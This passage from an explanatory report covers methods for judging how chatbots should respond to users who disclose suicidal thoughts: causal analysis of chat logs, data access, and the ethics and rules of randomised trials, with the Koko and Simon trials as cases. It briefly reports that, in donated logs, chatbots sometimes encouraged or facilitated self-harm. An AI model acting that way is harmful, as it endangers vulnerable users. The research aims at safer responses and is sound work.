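The team responded quickly, but most people did not answer. Text messages, which accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts, may explain the improvement in July, but the participants and staffing had also changed. In July clinicians worked around the clock on weekdays only, and 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend.

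Many of the people clinicians reached reported less risk than their questionnaires had suggested. In April, 22 people completed a short suicide screening with a clinician, and 15 answered no to all four main questions. These questions differ from the one on the PHQ-9, which also covers passing thoughts of being better off dead. People may also admit more to an app than to a stranger on the phone, in which case the clinician's assessment is not necessarily more accurate.

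Only one of the 71 full screenings in July found someone with current suicidal thoughts. This person had ignored earlier calls but replied to a text message a month later, describing concrete plans and declining to make a safety plan. The clinician contacted the county crisis service, which arranged a welfare check with local police. During the check, the person said they did not intend to die and was not taken to hospital. One case is not enough to tell whether the check prevented an attempt or taught the person not to answer such messages.

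In interviews, seven people whom clinicians had contacted said they appreciated the contact but were surprised by it, even when they remembered the app's warning that someone might call. Several wanted a clearer notice at sign-up. People who never answered might have viewed the contact less favourably.

Human review would be much harder for a general-purpose chatbot. In a test on conversations that experts had labelled, Sona's detector caught all 58 with active suicidal ideation and wrongly flagged only 2 of 309 that showed no sign of a crisis. The false-alarm test left out ambiguous conversations, so the detector may do worse in practice. But even if it kept these rates for a chatbot with 900 million weekly users, each having one conversation, and 0.15% of them were suicidal, it would produce about seven million alerts a week, and fewer than one in five would be correct.

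Glasner and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether the calls made anyone safer. About half of the people who initially reported thoughts of death or self-harm and repeated the questionnaire after 30 days no longer reported such thoughts, but many might have improved without a call.

In April, 48 of the 56 people who never answered the clinicians' calls had at least one more conversation with the chatbot, Sona, and 17 were still using it 30 days later. A company that adds human review therefore still has to decide what its chatbot says to people its clinicians can't reach.

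## Estimating the effect from chat records

AI companies have records of many conversations in which a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot either refused to talk or kept talking. Analysing these records exposes nobody to a new response, and they include the high-risk users whom most trials leave out. But the responses were not randomly assigned, so the analyst has to find out what determined which response each user received.

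### A comparison that points the wrong way

Another invented example shows how an analysis can make the safer policy look more harmful. Here refusing is safer than engaging, whereas the reply had no effect on risk in the earlier example of confounding. Suppose 10,000 users disclose suicidal thoughts, 1,000 with severe ideation and 9,000 with mild. A classifier (software that scores messages for risk) sends 80% of the severe group and 20% of the mild group to a scripted refusal, and the chatbot engages with everyone else. Harm means a suicide attempt within 90 days.

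| | Scripted refusal | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Severe users | 800, of whom 8% come to harm | 200, of whom 10% come to harm |
| Mild users | 1,800, of whom 0.8% come to harm | 7,200, of whom 1% come to harm |
| Everyone | 2,600, of whom 3.0% come to harm | 7,400, of whom 1.2% come to harm |

The refusal cuts harm by a fifth among severe users and by a fifth among mild users, but in the last row it looks 2.4 times as harmful as engagement. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, split this kind of difference into two parts for crisis counsellors, and the same step works here. If the chatbot had engaged with the 2,600 users it refused, 3.77% of them would have come to harm. The raw difference is therefore

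(3.02% − 3.77%) + (3.77% − 1.24%) = −0.75 + 2.53 = +1.78 points.

The first bracket is the effect of refusing on the people who were refused. The second is selection bias, the difference in risk the two groups would have had even under the same policy. Here the bias is more than three times as large as the effect and has the opposite sign.

Standardising removes the bias by giving both policies the same mix of users. In symbols,

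risk under policy a = Σₓ P(X = x) × P(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x),

where X is severity, A is the policy and Y is harm. Severe users are a tenth of the total, so the risk is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.8% = 1.52% under the refusal and 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.90% under engagement.

Weighting is another way to get the same answer. Each person is weighted by 1 / P(A = a | X), so each of the 200 severe users with whom the chatbot engaged counts five times, and together they represent all 1,000. When dozens of characteristics are recorded, most combinations contain too few people to compare directly, so analysts estimate each person's propensity score, the probability of receiving a given response based on everything recorded beforehand, and match or weight people by it. If the weighted groups still differ in something recorded before the disclosure, such as age or earlier use, the estimated scores are wrong.

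### Severity missing from the log

Standardising worked because the analyst knew who was severe. Suppose the analyst can identify only 60% of severe users from the log, regardless of which response they received, and counts the rest as mild. Standardised harm is then 2.25% under the refusal and 1.63% under engagement, so the refusal still looks 38% more harmful. The analyst would have to identify about 86% of severe users for the two policies even to look equally harmful.

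Risk labels based on chat records can miss what users don't disclose. *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection*, a review, cites a meta-analysis of people outside psychiatric care who died by suicide. Nearly 80% of them had not revealed suicidal intentions when surveyed beforehand. Chatbot users who disclose suicidal thoughts may still hold back a plan or a past attempt. Labels can also overstate risk. *Characterization of time-variant and time-invariant assessment of suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* describes false positives from people who write about their own past struggles in order to support others.

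Two studies of Reddit show how adjustment works on real text. In *Discovering Shifts to Suicidal Ideation from Mental Health Content in Social Media*, De Choudhury, Kiciman and colleagues (2016) compared two groups of 440 people who posted in mental health forums in early 2014. One group later that year posted in SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and the other posted only in the mental health forums. In *The Language of Social Support in Social Media*, De Choudhury and Kıcıman (2017) then asked whether the comments these people received had made a difference. For each of 11,278 words and phrases, they estimated how likely each user was to receive a comment containing it, sorted users into ten strata by this propensity score, and compared people within each stratum.

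They also had two raters read 200 pairs of posts from supposedly comparable users. In the lower strata, the pairs often did not match. One pair combined a post about American football with a post from someone who called themselves worthless. The researchers dropped these strata, so their published estimates each cover only 20% to 60% of users. Encouragement and messages of belonging were more common in comments containing words linked to lower risk. Information and simple acknowledgement of feelings were more common in comments containing words linked to higher risk, which included "medication" and "suicide".

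This is weak evidence that acknowledging someone's feelings is harmful. People who were already worse off probably received more comments about medication, and only two of the 20 protective words listed reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The outcome is also ambiguous. According to the 2016 study, the depression forum's guidelines send suicidal posts to SuicideWatch, and SuicideWatch's moderators take active steps to move such content there. A comment that persuaded someone to follow the guidelines would therefore count as raising their risk, even though it was a successful referral.

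De Choudhury and Kıcıman acknowledged that their data did not meet the assumptions needed for strong causal claims. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) later described their work more confidently, as having discovered language and supportive conversations that raised or lowered the risk of suicidal thoughts.

### Using the rule that assigned the responses

An analyst who knows how a platform assigns people to counsellors has less need to guess how severe their crises are. Crisis Text Line's counsellors choose their own shifts, but within a shift the platform assigns texters to them more or less at random. Texters differ by time of day, with suicidal ideation coming up in 28% of conversations at its morning peak and 22% in the afternoon, so Zhang and colleagues compared counsellors only with others on the same shift.

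If assignment within a shift is random, the comparison removes both recorded and unrecorded differences between texters. In practice, the platform prioritises clear cases of suicidal ideation, and experienced counsellors can take several conversations at once, so some bias may remain.

Confounding is easier to remove with chatbots because a chatbot's reply depends only on the text it receives, including its instructions and any memories of earlier chats, and on the random choices it makes while generating words. A past attempt that the user has never mentioned can affect the reply only by affecting that text. The company could therefore replay a conversation up to the disclosure 100 times, using the same version and settings, and count the refusals. If the chatbot refused 70 times, the user's propensity, meaning the probability of being refused, would be about 0.7. Weighting by these propensities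 would remove confounding, even from differences in severity that nobody recorded.

Replaying real conversations is practical. *DelusionEval* (2026) used 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals with chatbots, and tested how current models would continue them. A replay shows what another chatbot would write next, but not how the person would have answered. It also yields a useful propensity only when the reply varies from one replay to the next. A classifier that always gives the same message the same score adds no such variation.

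With a fixed classifier, the analyst can use its threshold instead. Suppose everyone who scores 0.5 or more receives the refusal, and 80% of severe users and 20% of mild users happen to score that high. People who score 0.49 and 0.51 should be nearly alike, yet they receive different responses. The effect at the threshold c is

lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s],

which is the average outcome just above c minus the average just below it, where S is the score. This method is called regression discontinuity. It assumes that nothing else relevant changes at the same score, which would be false if the company also sent those users' conversations for human review.

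A shortage of users just above the threshold would be a warning sign, because people may have learned which words trigger the refusal and now avoid them. A jump at the threshold in something the response could not have changed, such as age, would be another. Even without these problems, the result applies only to borderline users, and detecting a fall in harm from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 of them on each side of the threshold.

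### Severity that changes during the conversation

A chatbot's replies also depend on how the conversation is going. Zhang and colleagues give the example of counsellors who say "you're welcome" after a texter thanks them. Those conversations probably went well, but saying "you're welcome" more often would not improve other conversations.

To deal with this, they measured each counsellor's habits in one half of their conversations and the outcomes in the other half. They studied 4,861 counsellors who had each taken at least 80 conversations, and looked at whether texters rated the conversation as helpful and whether it came to a proper close or the texter stopped replying. Counsellors with longer conversations had seemed much better at reaching a proper close, but most of this link disappeared when they split the conversations, and what remained was not significant within shifts. The apparent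 benefit of a positive tone also seemed to come largely from texters who were easier to help. Counsellors who wrote longer messages or echoed the texter's language still received better ratings.

An earlier study, *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016), shows what can happen without the split. It ranked counsellors by how often texters felt better afterwards, then compared the language of the top 40 and the bottom 40. The more successful counsellors used fewer generic, template-like replies and asked more questions to check their understanding. Their cases did not appear easier, since both groups dealt with similar issues, worked similar shifts and took the first texter in the queue about equally often (60.1% and 60.3%).

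Every counsellor in the study was engaging with the texter, so this is weak evidence against scripts. The more successful counsellors also received slightly longer opening explanations, which gave them more to respond to. The ranking used only conversations of at least 30 messages, so it left out people who stopped texting early.

The two studies had different results on echoing the texter's words. Althoff and colleagues found that more successful counsellors' replies to the texter's opening explanation were less similar to the texter's words, while Zhang and colleagues found better ratings for counsellors whose messages were more similar overall. The studies compared different messages and measured different outcomes, so both results may be right, but neither is a safe basis for instructing a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues also note that long messages may be a sign of some other skill, such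 as eloquence, in which case telling counsellors to write more would achieve little.

An evaluator could apply the same split to chatbots by measuring each version's persistence with simulated users, as Nepal and colleagues did, and then comparing outcomes among real users of those versions. That way, the real users' reactions could not affect the measure of persistence.

Splitting does not help when the response changes within one conversation. Suppose the classifier checks the same 1,000 severe users again after the first reply. Half of those it refused are calmer, compared with a quarter of those the chatbot engaged with. Harm follows in 12% of the users who are still distressed and 4% of those who are calmer, whatever the second reply is. The risk is therefore 8% with two refusals and 10% with two engaging replies, as before. At the second check, the classifier refuses 80% of the distressed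 users and 20% of the calmer ones.

| Analysis | Refused twice | Engaged twice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore distress at the second check | 10.4% | 7.4% |
| Compare only people who are still distressed | 12% | 12% |
| Compare only people who are calmer | 4% | 4% |
| Weight by the probability of each reply | 8% | 10% |

Ignoring the later distress makes the refusal look worse, because the distressed users are the ones whom the classifier refuses again. Comparing people with the same later distress makes the policies look equal, because it removes the very improvement that the first refusal produced. Only weighting gives the right answer. Each person's weight is

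wᵢ = Πₜ 1 / P(Aᵢₜ | everything recorded before reply t),

the product of one term for each reply. A model fitted to the weighted data, which describes the average outcome under each sequence of replies, is a marginal structural model. The analyst still has to choose its form. A model in which each refusal lowers risk by one point would match the table, but it would be wrong about people who received one refusal, since only the first reply matters here.

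The method requires a record of everything that affected both the replies and the outcome. It also becomes unstable in long conversations, because someone who received ten replies that each had a 20% probability would count as almost ten million people. When a few users account for most of the total weight, the estimate is nearly worthless. An evaluator can reduce the problem by comparing policies that make only one or two decisions after a disclosure.

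Real chatbot logs contain this kind of feedback. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot sent it. They note that such messages could cause heavy use or result from it.

### Users who leave or go elsewhere

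A chat log shows a later suicide attempt only if the user returns and mentions it. Suppose 40% of the severe users who received the refusal return, compared with 80% of those who received engagement. An analyst who counted everyone with no reported attempt as unharmed would record harm in 3.2% of the first group and 8% of the second, and would conclude that refusing cuts harm by 60%. The true rates are 8% and 10%, a reduction of 20%.

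The standard remedy is to weight the users who return so that they also represent those who don't. Each returning user would count 2.5 times after a refusal and 1.25 times after engagement, which restores the true rates of 8% and 10%. This works only if people who return have the same risk as people with similar records who stay away. It cannot work for deaths, because users who die cannot return. A large difference in return rates between policies suggests that the analysis needs outcome data from outside the chat.

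The counselling studies had the same difficulty. Only 19.2% of conversations in Althoff and colleagues' study had an answer to the follow-up question. In Zhang and colleagues' data, texters rated 29% of conversations, and 87% of those ratings were positive. Counsellors who received more ratings did not receive noticeably better ones, which gives some reassurance about comparisons between counsellors but does not establish that texters who left no rating were helped as often as those who did.

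People who switch to another chatbot after a refusal cause a different error. If half of the severe users who are refused move to a rival that engages with them, and their risk rises from 8% to the engagement group's 10%, the refusal group's average risk becomes 9%. The difference measured in health records would then be one percentage point, half the effect on people who accept the refusal.

One company's log can't show which users switched to another chatbot, and medical notes are unlikely to identify them either. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of young Americans, 63.3% of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. The analyst would have to ask a random sample of users, including those who left. One person may also hold several accounts, so someone who opens a new account after a refusal could appear in the log as a different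 user disclosing for the first time.

### Responses that some users never receive

All of these adjustments require positivity, which means that every kind of user has some chance of receiving each response. If the classifier sent every severe user to the refusal, the log would contain no data on how severe users fare under engagement. Their risk under engagement could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall risk under engagement could be anywhere between 0.9% and 10.9%. Statistical software may still produce a precise-looking figure by assuming that severe users respond to engagement as mild users do.

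Near-violations also make the estimate unreliable. If the chatbot engaged with only 20 of the 1,000 severe users, about two of those 20 would come to harm, and each would count 50 times in the estimate. One more case of harm would raise the estimated risk for severe users from 10% to 15%. The analyst can leave out the kinds of users who almost always receive the same response, but the estimate then no longer applies to them, and they may be the people at highest risk.

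When responses do vary, the log can also be used to estimate the results of a policy that the company has never adopted. This is off-policy evaluation, and its basic formula is

estimated risk = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / μ(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)] Yᵢ,

where μ is the probability of the response under the policy that produced the log and π is its probability under the new one. Suppose the company is considering refusing all severe users and engaging with all mild ones. Severe users who received the refusal count 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times, as do mild users who received engagement, and everyone else counts zero times. The estimate is (64 × 1.25 + 72 × 1.25) / 10,000 = 1.70%. The current policy's rate is also 1.70%. In this example the sensible-sounding change would achieve almost nothing, because moving 1,800 mild users from refusal to engagement does nearly as much harm as the other change prevents.

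Zhang and colleagues ran a similar exercise for counsellors. They used each counsellor's habits in their first 40 conversations to predict who would receive better ratings, and estimated what would have happened if the top quarter had taken every conversation in a shift. Estimated ratings improved in 74% of shifts. But their model picked the better-rated of two counsellors only 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the simulation assumed that the chosen counsellors could handle the extra work equally well. They describe the simulation as a check to make before an experiment, not a substitute for one.

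Off-policy evaluation cannot assess a response that the old chatbot almost never gave, such as asking what stops someone from calling a crisis line. Because replies vary in wording, the analyst also has to group them into types such as "refusal", but a new chatbot's refusals may differ from the old one's. A company can test its method by using old logs to predict the results of a change it later made, then comparing the prediction with the actual results.

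### Model updates as natural experiments

An update that changes the response for everyone on the same day provides a comparison that does not depend on severity. If the company in the example switched to engaging with everybody, harm should rise from 1.70% to 1.90%. Because harm could rise for other reasons, as with the fall in suicides after the launch of 988, the analyst also needs users whose chatbot did not change. Suppose harm goes from 1.70% to 2.10% in the updated app and from 1.70% to 1.90% in another app that kept the old version. The difference-in-differences estimate is

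(2.10 − 1.70) − (1.90 − 1.70) = 0.20 points.

This comparison assumes that harm would have changed by the same amount in both apps without the update, which is doubtful if harm was already changing differently in the two apps before it. The number of disclosures also needs checking, because a warmer chatbot may lead more people with mild ideation to disclose. That would lower the rate of harm among people who disclose even if the new response helped nobody.

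Persistence fell between GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, so updates do change how chatbots handle a crisis. But a new model also differs in tone, accuracy and much else, so researchers could not attribute a change in harm to persistence alone. An update that changed only the instructions for crisis conversations would be far more informative. Even then, detecting a rise from 1.70% to 1.90% would require about 69,000 people who disclosed before the update and as many who disclosed after it.

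### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

No check can prove that an analysis has adjusted for everything, but the analyst can calculate how strong a missing factor would need to be to overturn the result. Suppose the factor is at most g times as common in one response group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of harm by at most h. The most it can distort the risk ratio is by a factor of

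B = gh / (g + h − 1).

After standardising, the risk ratio for refusal compared with engagement is 0.8, so the ratio for engagement compared with refusal is 1.25. If g and h are equal, B reaches 1.25 when both are about 1.8, a value called the E-value. A factor that was 1.8 times as common among users who received engagement, and that raised their risk 1.8-fold, could therefore account for the whole apparent benefit of refusing.

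Whether 1.8 is large depends on the setting. In the example, severe crises are about 11 times as common in the refusal group and multiply risk by 10. A missing factor with a small fraction of that strength, such as past attempts that users did not mention, would be enough to reverse the conclusion. Estimates of effects as small as a chatbot's reply might plausibly have will nearly always be this fragile unless the analyst knows how the responses were assigned.

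The analyst can also compare the groups' emergency visits for self-harm in the month before disclosure, which the chatbot's response could not have affected. If people who received the refusal had more of these visits, even after adjustment, the groups were not comparable to begin with.

### Who can see the records

Researchers outside the companies have so far worked mostly with public or donated conversations. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a classifier on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. It counted 1,317 (0.21%) as concerning mental health under a definition that required a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 30,394 (4.90%) under one that accepted any mental health content. An evaluator who chose the wider definition would therefore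 study a very different group of people.

The classifier caught 87% of the mental health conversations in a test sample and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If it wrongly flagged conversations at the same rate across the whole collection, these errors alone could account for nearly all of the 4.90%. The collection also contains no information on what happened to the users.

Companies can analyse many more conversations. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites two analyses of what people talk about, one of about a million ChatGPT conversations and another, by Anthropic, of a million Claude conversations. The systematic review *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) calls for follow-up studies of how chatbots' responses affect clinical outcomes in real-world settings.

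Donated logs are richer but highly selected. Moore and colleagues obtained 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use they or their families considered psychologically harmful. Their software flagged 81 user messages as expressing suicidal or self-harm thoughts, and two researchers confirmed 69 of them. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These figures are good evidence that chatbots gave dangerous replies in real conversations. They can't show how common such replies are, or whether the replies changed what anyone did, because the sample included only people whose chatbot use had been reported as harmful.

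Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of adverse events, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and public health authorities. Such records would be valuable, but researchers would also need a comparison group, so companies would have to include records from a random sample of the other users who disclosed suicidal thoughts. Among severe users in the invented dataset, 76% of those harmed had received the refusal, compared with 80% of all severe users, which correctly indicates a benefit. Pooling users of all severities misleadingly suggests harm, because 46% of the about 170 people harmed had received the refusal, compared with 26% of all users.

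One model for access is Crisis Text Line, where researchers apply to use anonymised conversations and both texters and counsellors have consented to research. Zhang and colleagues also had ethics board approval. McBain and colleagues needed neither consent nor a full ethics review, because their collection was already public and stripped of identifying details. That is weaker protection for conversations about suicide, since a detailed account of someone's life can identify them without a name. For this reason, De Choudhury and Kıcıman paraphrased the public posts they printed.

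Most of these analyses do not require outsiders to read the conversations. The company could run the classifier and the replays itself and give researchers one row per disclosure, with the severity score, chatbot version, response, probability of that response and anything else the user saw. An independent body could match these rows to hospital and death records and remove the identities before anyone analysed them. Researchers would still need to read a sample of conversations to check the labels, preferably on a secure system from which they could export only totals. Even totals could identify people in small groups, because a suicide attempt by one teenager in a small town on a known date may be easy to recognise.

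A company that controls access to chat records can choose to release only those that make it look good. Moore and colleagues ask companies to publish the results of their safety research whatever they find. A promise to do so is most credible if the company makes it, and fixes the method of analysis, before anyone has seen the outcomes.

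## Running experiments with people at risk

Chat records show only how people fared after responses a chatbot has already given. A randomised trial can test a new response and removes confounding, but it means randomly choosing how the chatbot answers someone who may be close to suicide. Some people think researchers should never do this.

### The argument against randomising

The argument against comparing two chatbot responses in a trial with people in a suicidal crisis is that one response may be worse than the other. The trial would then give some people the worse one, and any death that resulted would be irreversible. People in a suicidal crisis also cannot weigh up a consent form as they would on an ordinary day.

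The usual reply to the first premise appeals to equipoise, or uncertainty among experts about which of two treatments is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that a trial can be ethical when the expert community is divided, even if individual doctors prefer one treatment. Frances and Freedenthal disagree in this way about whether a chatbot should keep talking to someone with suicidal thoughts.

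But equipoise may exist for some users and not others. When someone intends to attempt suicide soon, both Freedenthal and Whiteside want a trained person to take over, so researchers could not justify leaving that user with only a chatbot in a trial. There is also no equipoise about a badly built version of either policy, so an audit with simulated users has to come before any trial.

The second premise is partly true. Van der Burgt and colleagues asked visitors to the Dutch helpline's website to read an information page and give consent. More than 1,200 people with severe suicidal thoughts did so and entered the trial, so such thoughts do not make consent impossible. However, about 3,800 people complete the site's self-test in a typical month, and only 2,124 finished the trial's screening questions in two months. If traffic was normal, only about 28% of the people who took the self-test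 finished them. A consent form can also delay help for someone who needs it immediately.

A company could avoid this delay by asking a broad sample of users for consent in advance, when most of them are not in crisis. It should make this request separately from the terms of service and state plainly that the chatbot may respond to suicidal thoughts in different ways. Some people will forget that they agreed, so the company should remind them from time to time and make it easy to withdraw. Those who agree may differ from those who don't, which limits whom the results apply to but does not bias the comparison between policies.

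The reply to the third premise is that companies already use untested policies on millions of people. Suppose a million people a year disclose suicidal thoughts to a company's chatbot, and the worse of two policies raises the share who attempt suicide from 2% to 2.4%. If the company adopts the worse policy without testing it, that policy will lead to 4,000 more attempts a year than the better one. A trial with 80% power to detect the difference would assign about 21,000 people to each policy, so the worse one would lead to about 84 more attempts.

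This is a strong reason to run trials, but it does not justify every trial. If the company was already using the better policy, those 84 attempts would not have happened without the trial. The people harmed by the worse policy would also not be the future users who benefit from the results. Researchers still need to get consent and to stop the trial quickly if one policy looks dangerous.

### Whether asking about suicide is harmful

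Trials also have to ask people about suicidal thoughts. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, a 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues, examined 13 studies of this question. None found a statistically significant increase in suicidal ideation among the people asked. This is good evidence that a few careful questions are safe, but it does not cover a chatbot that asks the same question repeatedly.

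The 2007 crisis line study interviewed hundreds of suicidal callers within weeks of their calls. Hunt and colleagues were therefore too sweeping when they wrote in 2018 that ethical issues rule out traditional before-and-after follow-up of acutely suicidal people. However, follow-up studies often miss the people in most danger.

### What the rules require

In the United States, the main rules for research on people are called the Common Rule. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the Department of Health and Human Services, defines a clinical trial as a study that assigns people to interventions to evaluate the effects on health-related outcomes. A study that assigned users to one of two chatbot response policies and compared the number of suicide attempts would fit this definition. Where the rule applies, an institutional review board, a committee that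 reviews research ethics, would have to approve the trial, and participants would normally have to give informed consent.

But the rule covers only research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, so it may not cover an experiment that a company pays for itself. The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", so a company might describe an experiment as product improvement. If a company runs the experiment and gives university researchers only anonymous data, the researchers may not count as studying human subjects.

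Companies still have to obey other laws. The Common Rule leaves stricter state laws in force, and the state chatbot laws that require a referral contain no obvious exception for users in an experiment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows some emergency research without consent, under conditions listed in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. Participants must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research must offer them the prospect of direct benefit. Their medical condition must prevent them from consenting, and there must be no reasonable way to identify likely participants in advance. According to UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings*, the US health department's waiver is essentially identical, but it excludes research involving prisoners or pregnant women, among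 others.

A chatbot trial would probably not qualify for the exception. Someone who can describe their suicidal thoughts in writing can often decide whether to join a study, and a company can ask users long before any crisis. The exception is still a useful model because it requires extra protections. Researchers must consult the communities that participants will come from, announce the study publicly before it starts, publish the results and appoint an independent committee to monitor the data. A chatbot company could do all of this even if the law did not require it.

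Minors need further protection. The FDA's rules, listed in Counsel Stack's *Protection of Human Subjects*, have separate categories for studies that pose no more than minimal risk and for riskier studies that may directly benefit the participant. Researchers normally need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. Getting a parent's permission is difficult when a teenager has told a chatbot something they are hiding from their parents, because the request could reveal it.

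Trials with suicidal teenagers are nevertheless possible. In *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth*, Gorka, Fuller and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 51 people aged 14 to 18 with recent suicidal ideation to plan for a crisis over chat, to do so in person, or to make a safety plan by themselves online. Two weeks later, about 40% no longer reported suicidal thoughts in the past week, with no difference between the groups. The trial was far too small to show that the three methods were equally safe, but it is a good precedent because every group received help. A trial in which a chatbot might refuse to engage with some teenagers would be much harder to defend, so researchers should begin such trials with adults.

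### Consent and secrecy at Koko

The trial on the app Koko shows how a large experiment can take place with little outside review. Jaroszewski and colleagues assigned people to the barrier messages or the control group using a tool that Koko already had for comparing versions of its app, such as different colour schemes. Users had accepted terms allowing Koko to collect their posts and share them for research. The paper reports that Harvard's review board approved the analysis of "preexisting, anonymous data". Koko did not record ages, but the average age in a separate survey of its users was 18, so the trial probably included many minors.

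Accepting terms of service is weak consent. Few people read them, and those who do cannot tell from a general sentence about research that an app may vary its response to a crisis. The barrier messages were a small addition to a referral that everyone received, so the stakes were fairly low. The same terms would be a much weaker basis for assigning people to a chatbot that refuses to talk.

Jaroszewski and colleagues raised some of these questions themselves, asking how much apps should tell users about experiments and whether an experiment in a health app should have to offer a better balance of benefit to risk than one in, say, a financial app. They also gave up some scientific precision for safety by not showing barrier messages to people who said they were very likely to use a crisis service, since the messages might have delayed them.

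Stony Brook University's review board decided that the university's part in the later Koko trial by Cohen and colleagues was not human subjects research, because Koko had collected the data and the university's researchers only analysed it without names. The board may have applied the rules correctly, but this left nobody outside Koko responsible for deciding whether the experiment should go ahead.

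In another Koko experiment, disputed in January 2023, people supporting other users could have GPT-3 draft a reply and then edit, send or reject it. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the test produced 30,000 messages for about 4,000 people. Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, wrote on Twitter that recipients rated these messages significantly higher than ones people had written alone, but that the approach "didn't work" once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived vulnerable people.

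Morris said this was a misunderstanding. He said Koko had explained the feature when users joined, the messages carried a label saying a bot had helped write them, and "people" in the tweet meant himself and the Koko team. Even if he is right, no review board had examined the test. The medical ethicist Art Caplan, quoted in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, said the company's conduct was an ideal way to set back the use of AI in mental health.

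The anger came from Twitter users rather than Koko users, so the dispute is weak evidence of what people in an experiment would object to. But it shows that an experiment can quickly lose public trust if people suspect secrecy, even when recipients liked the messages. A company should be able to show exactly what it told participants and when.

According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Morris also argued that the test did not need informed consent because Koko used no personal information and did not plan to publish the study. If this reasoning is correct, companies face the fewest restrictions on experiments they don't publish. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told Gizmodo that companies in this industry tend not to publish failed experiments.

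### A carefully reviewed trial that found harm

Simon and colleagues' trial of outpatients had far more oversight. Each week, software searched health records for adults who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. Before anyone contacted them, it randomly assigned them to usual care, an offer of care management or an offer of online skills training. The invitations described the study, its risks and the option to decline. Researchers never contacted the usual-care group, who did not know they were in a trial.

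This is a modified Zelen design. Its advantage is that the results apply to everyone a health system would offer the programmes to, including people who ignore the offer. Enrolling only people who agreed in advance to outreach would have tested the programmes on an unusually willing group.

The design required review boards to waive consent for the random assignment, which they could do only if the research posed no more than minimal risk. Under the Common Rule, minimal risk means that the research itself adds no more risk than people meet in daily life or routine examinations. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* argues that the study met this standard because the patients' high risk existed before the study, people in usual care would receive the same treatment as they would without the study, and everyone else would receive only an offer that they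 could decline.

The skills training appeared to cause harm. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* reports self-harm in 206 of the 6,227 people offered it and 162 of the 6,187 in usual care, or about seven more people per thousand. People in contact with a skills coach might have been more willing to seek care after self-harm, which would make the increase look larger than it was. But self-harm leading to hospitalization or death, which is less likely to go untreated, was also 34% more common, although this result was uncertain, with a confidence interval from a 6% reduction to a 91% increase.

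This result is one of the best arguments for running trials. The programme taught skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a well-supported treatment, and people with experience of suicidal thoughts had helped design it. A health system could easily have adopted it in good faith. Without a comparison group, nobody would have noticed an extra seven cases per thousand among people who were already at high risk.

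The trial also supports caution, because review boards had accepted the offer as a minimal-risk intervention and some of the people offered it probably came to harm as a result. Nearly 45% of those assigned to skills training never answered the invitations and so had not actively agreed to anything. A chatbot trial would have a weaker case for waiving consent, because users could not decline the chatbot's reply before seeing it, whereas participants in this trial could ignore the invitations.

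The reason for the harm is unclear. The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* suggests that four skills taken from a full course of therapy and offered without in-person contact may not work as they do within the full course. Simon and colleagues thought some patients might have found the limited programmes disappointing and become more discouraged. A chatbot that starts a supportive conversation and then cuts it off could plausibly have a similar effect.

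Simon and colleagues, who tested two specific low-intensity programmes, also wrote that the results "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk" (quoted in Psychiatric News, 2022). Everyone in the trial had access to specialist mental health care, which many chatbot users lack, and SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* says the programmes might work differently for people without it.

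### Why the monitoring missed the harm

*Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed, 2021) describes a trial that an independent data and safety monitoring board reviewed three times a year. To respect patients' wishes, one review board had ruled that the interim safety checks could not include data on people who actively declined a programme. This made the monitoring board's job harder. Nobody in usual care could decline, so the rule removed people only from the groups offered a programme.

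Suppose 20% of people would decline the programme if offered it. Those people have a 1% risk of self-harm and everyone else has a 3% risk, so the risk in usual care, which includes both groups, is 2.6%. If the safety check leaves out people who declined the programme, the risk in the programme's group would appear to be 3%, and a programme with no effect would seem to raise the risk by about 15%.

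The last report to the board, in 2019, showed a warning sign. The programmers then had permission to add everyone back, and when they did, the difference fell below the warning threshold. The board recommended that the trial continue. The final analysis, with more complete data, did find the increase in self-harm.

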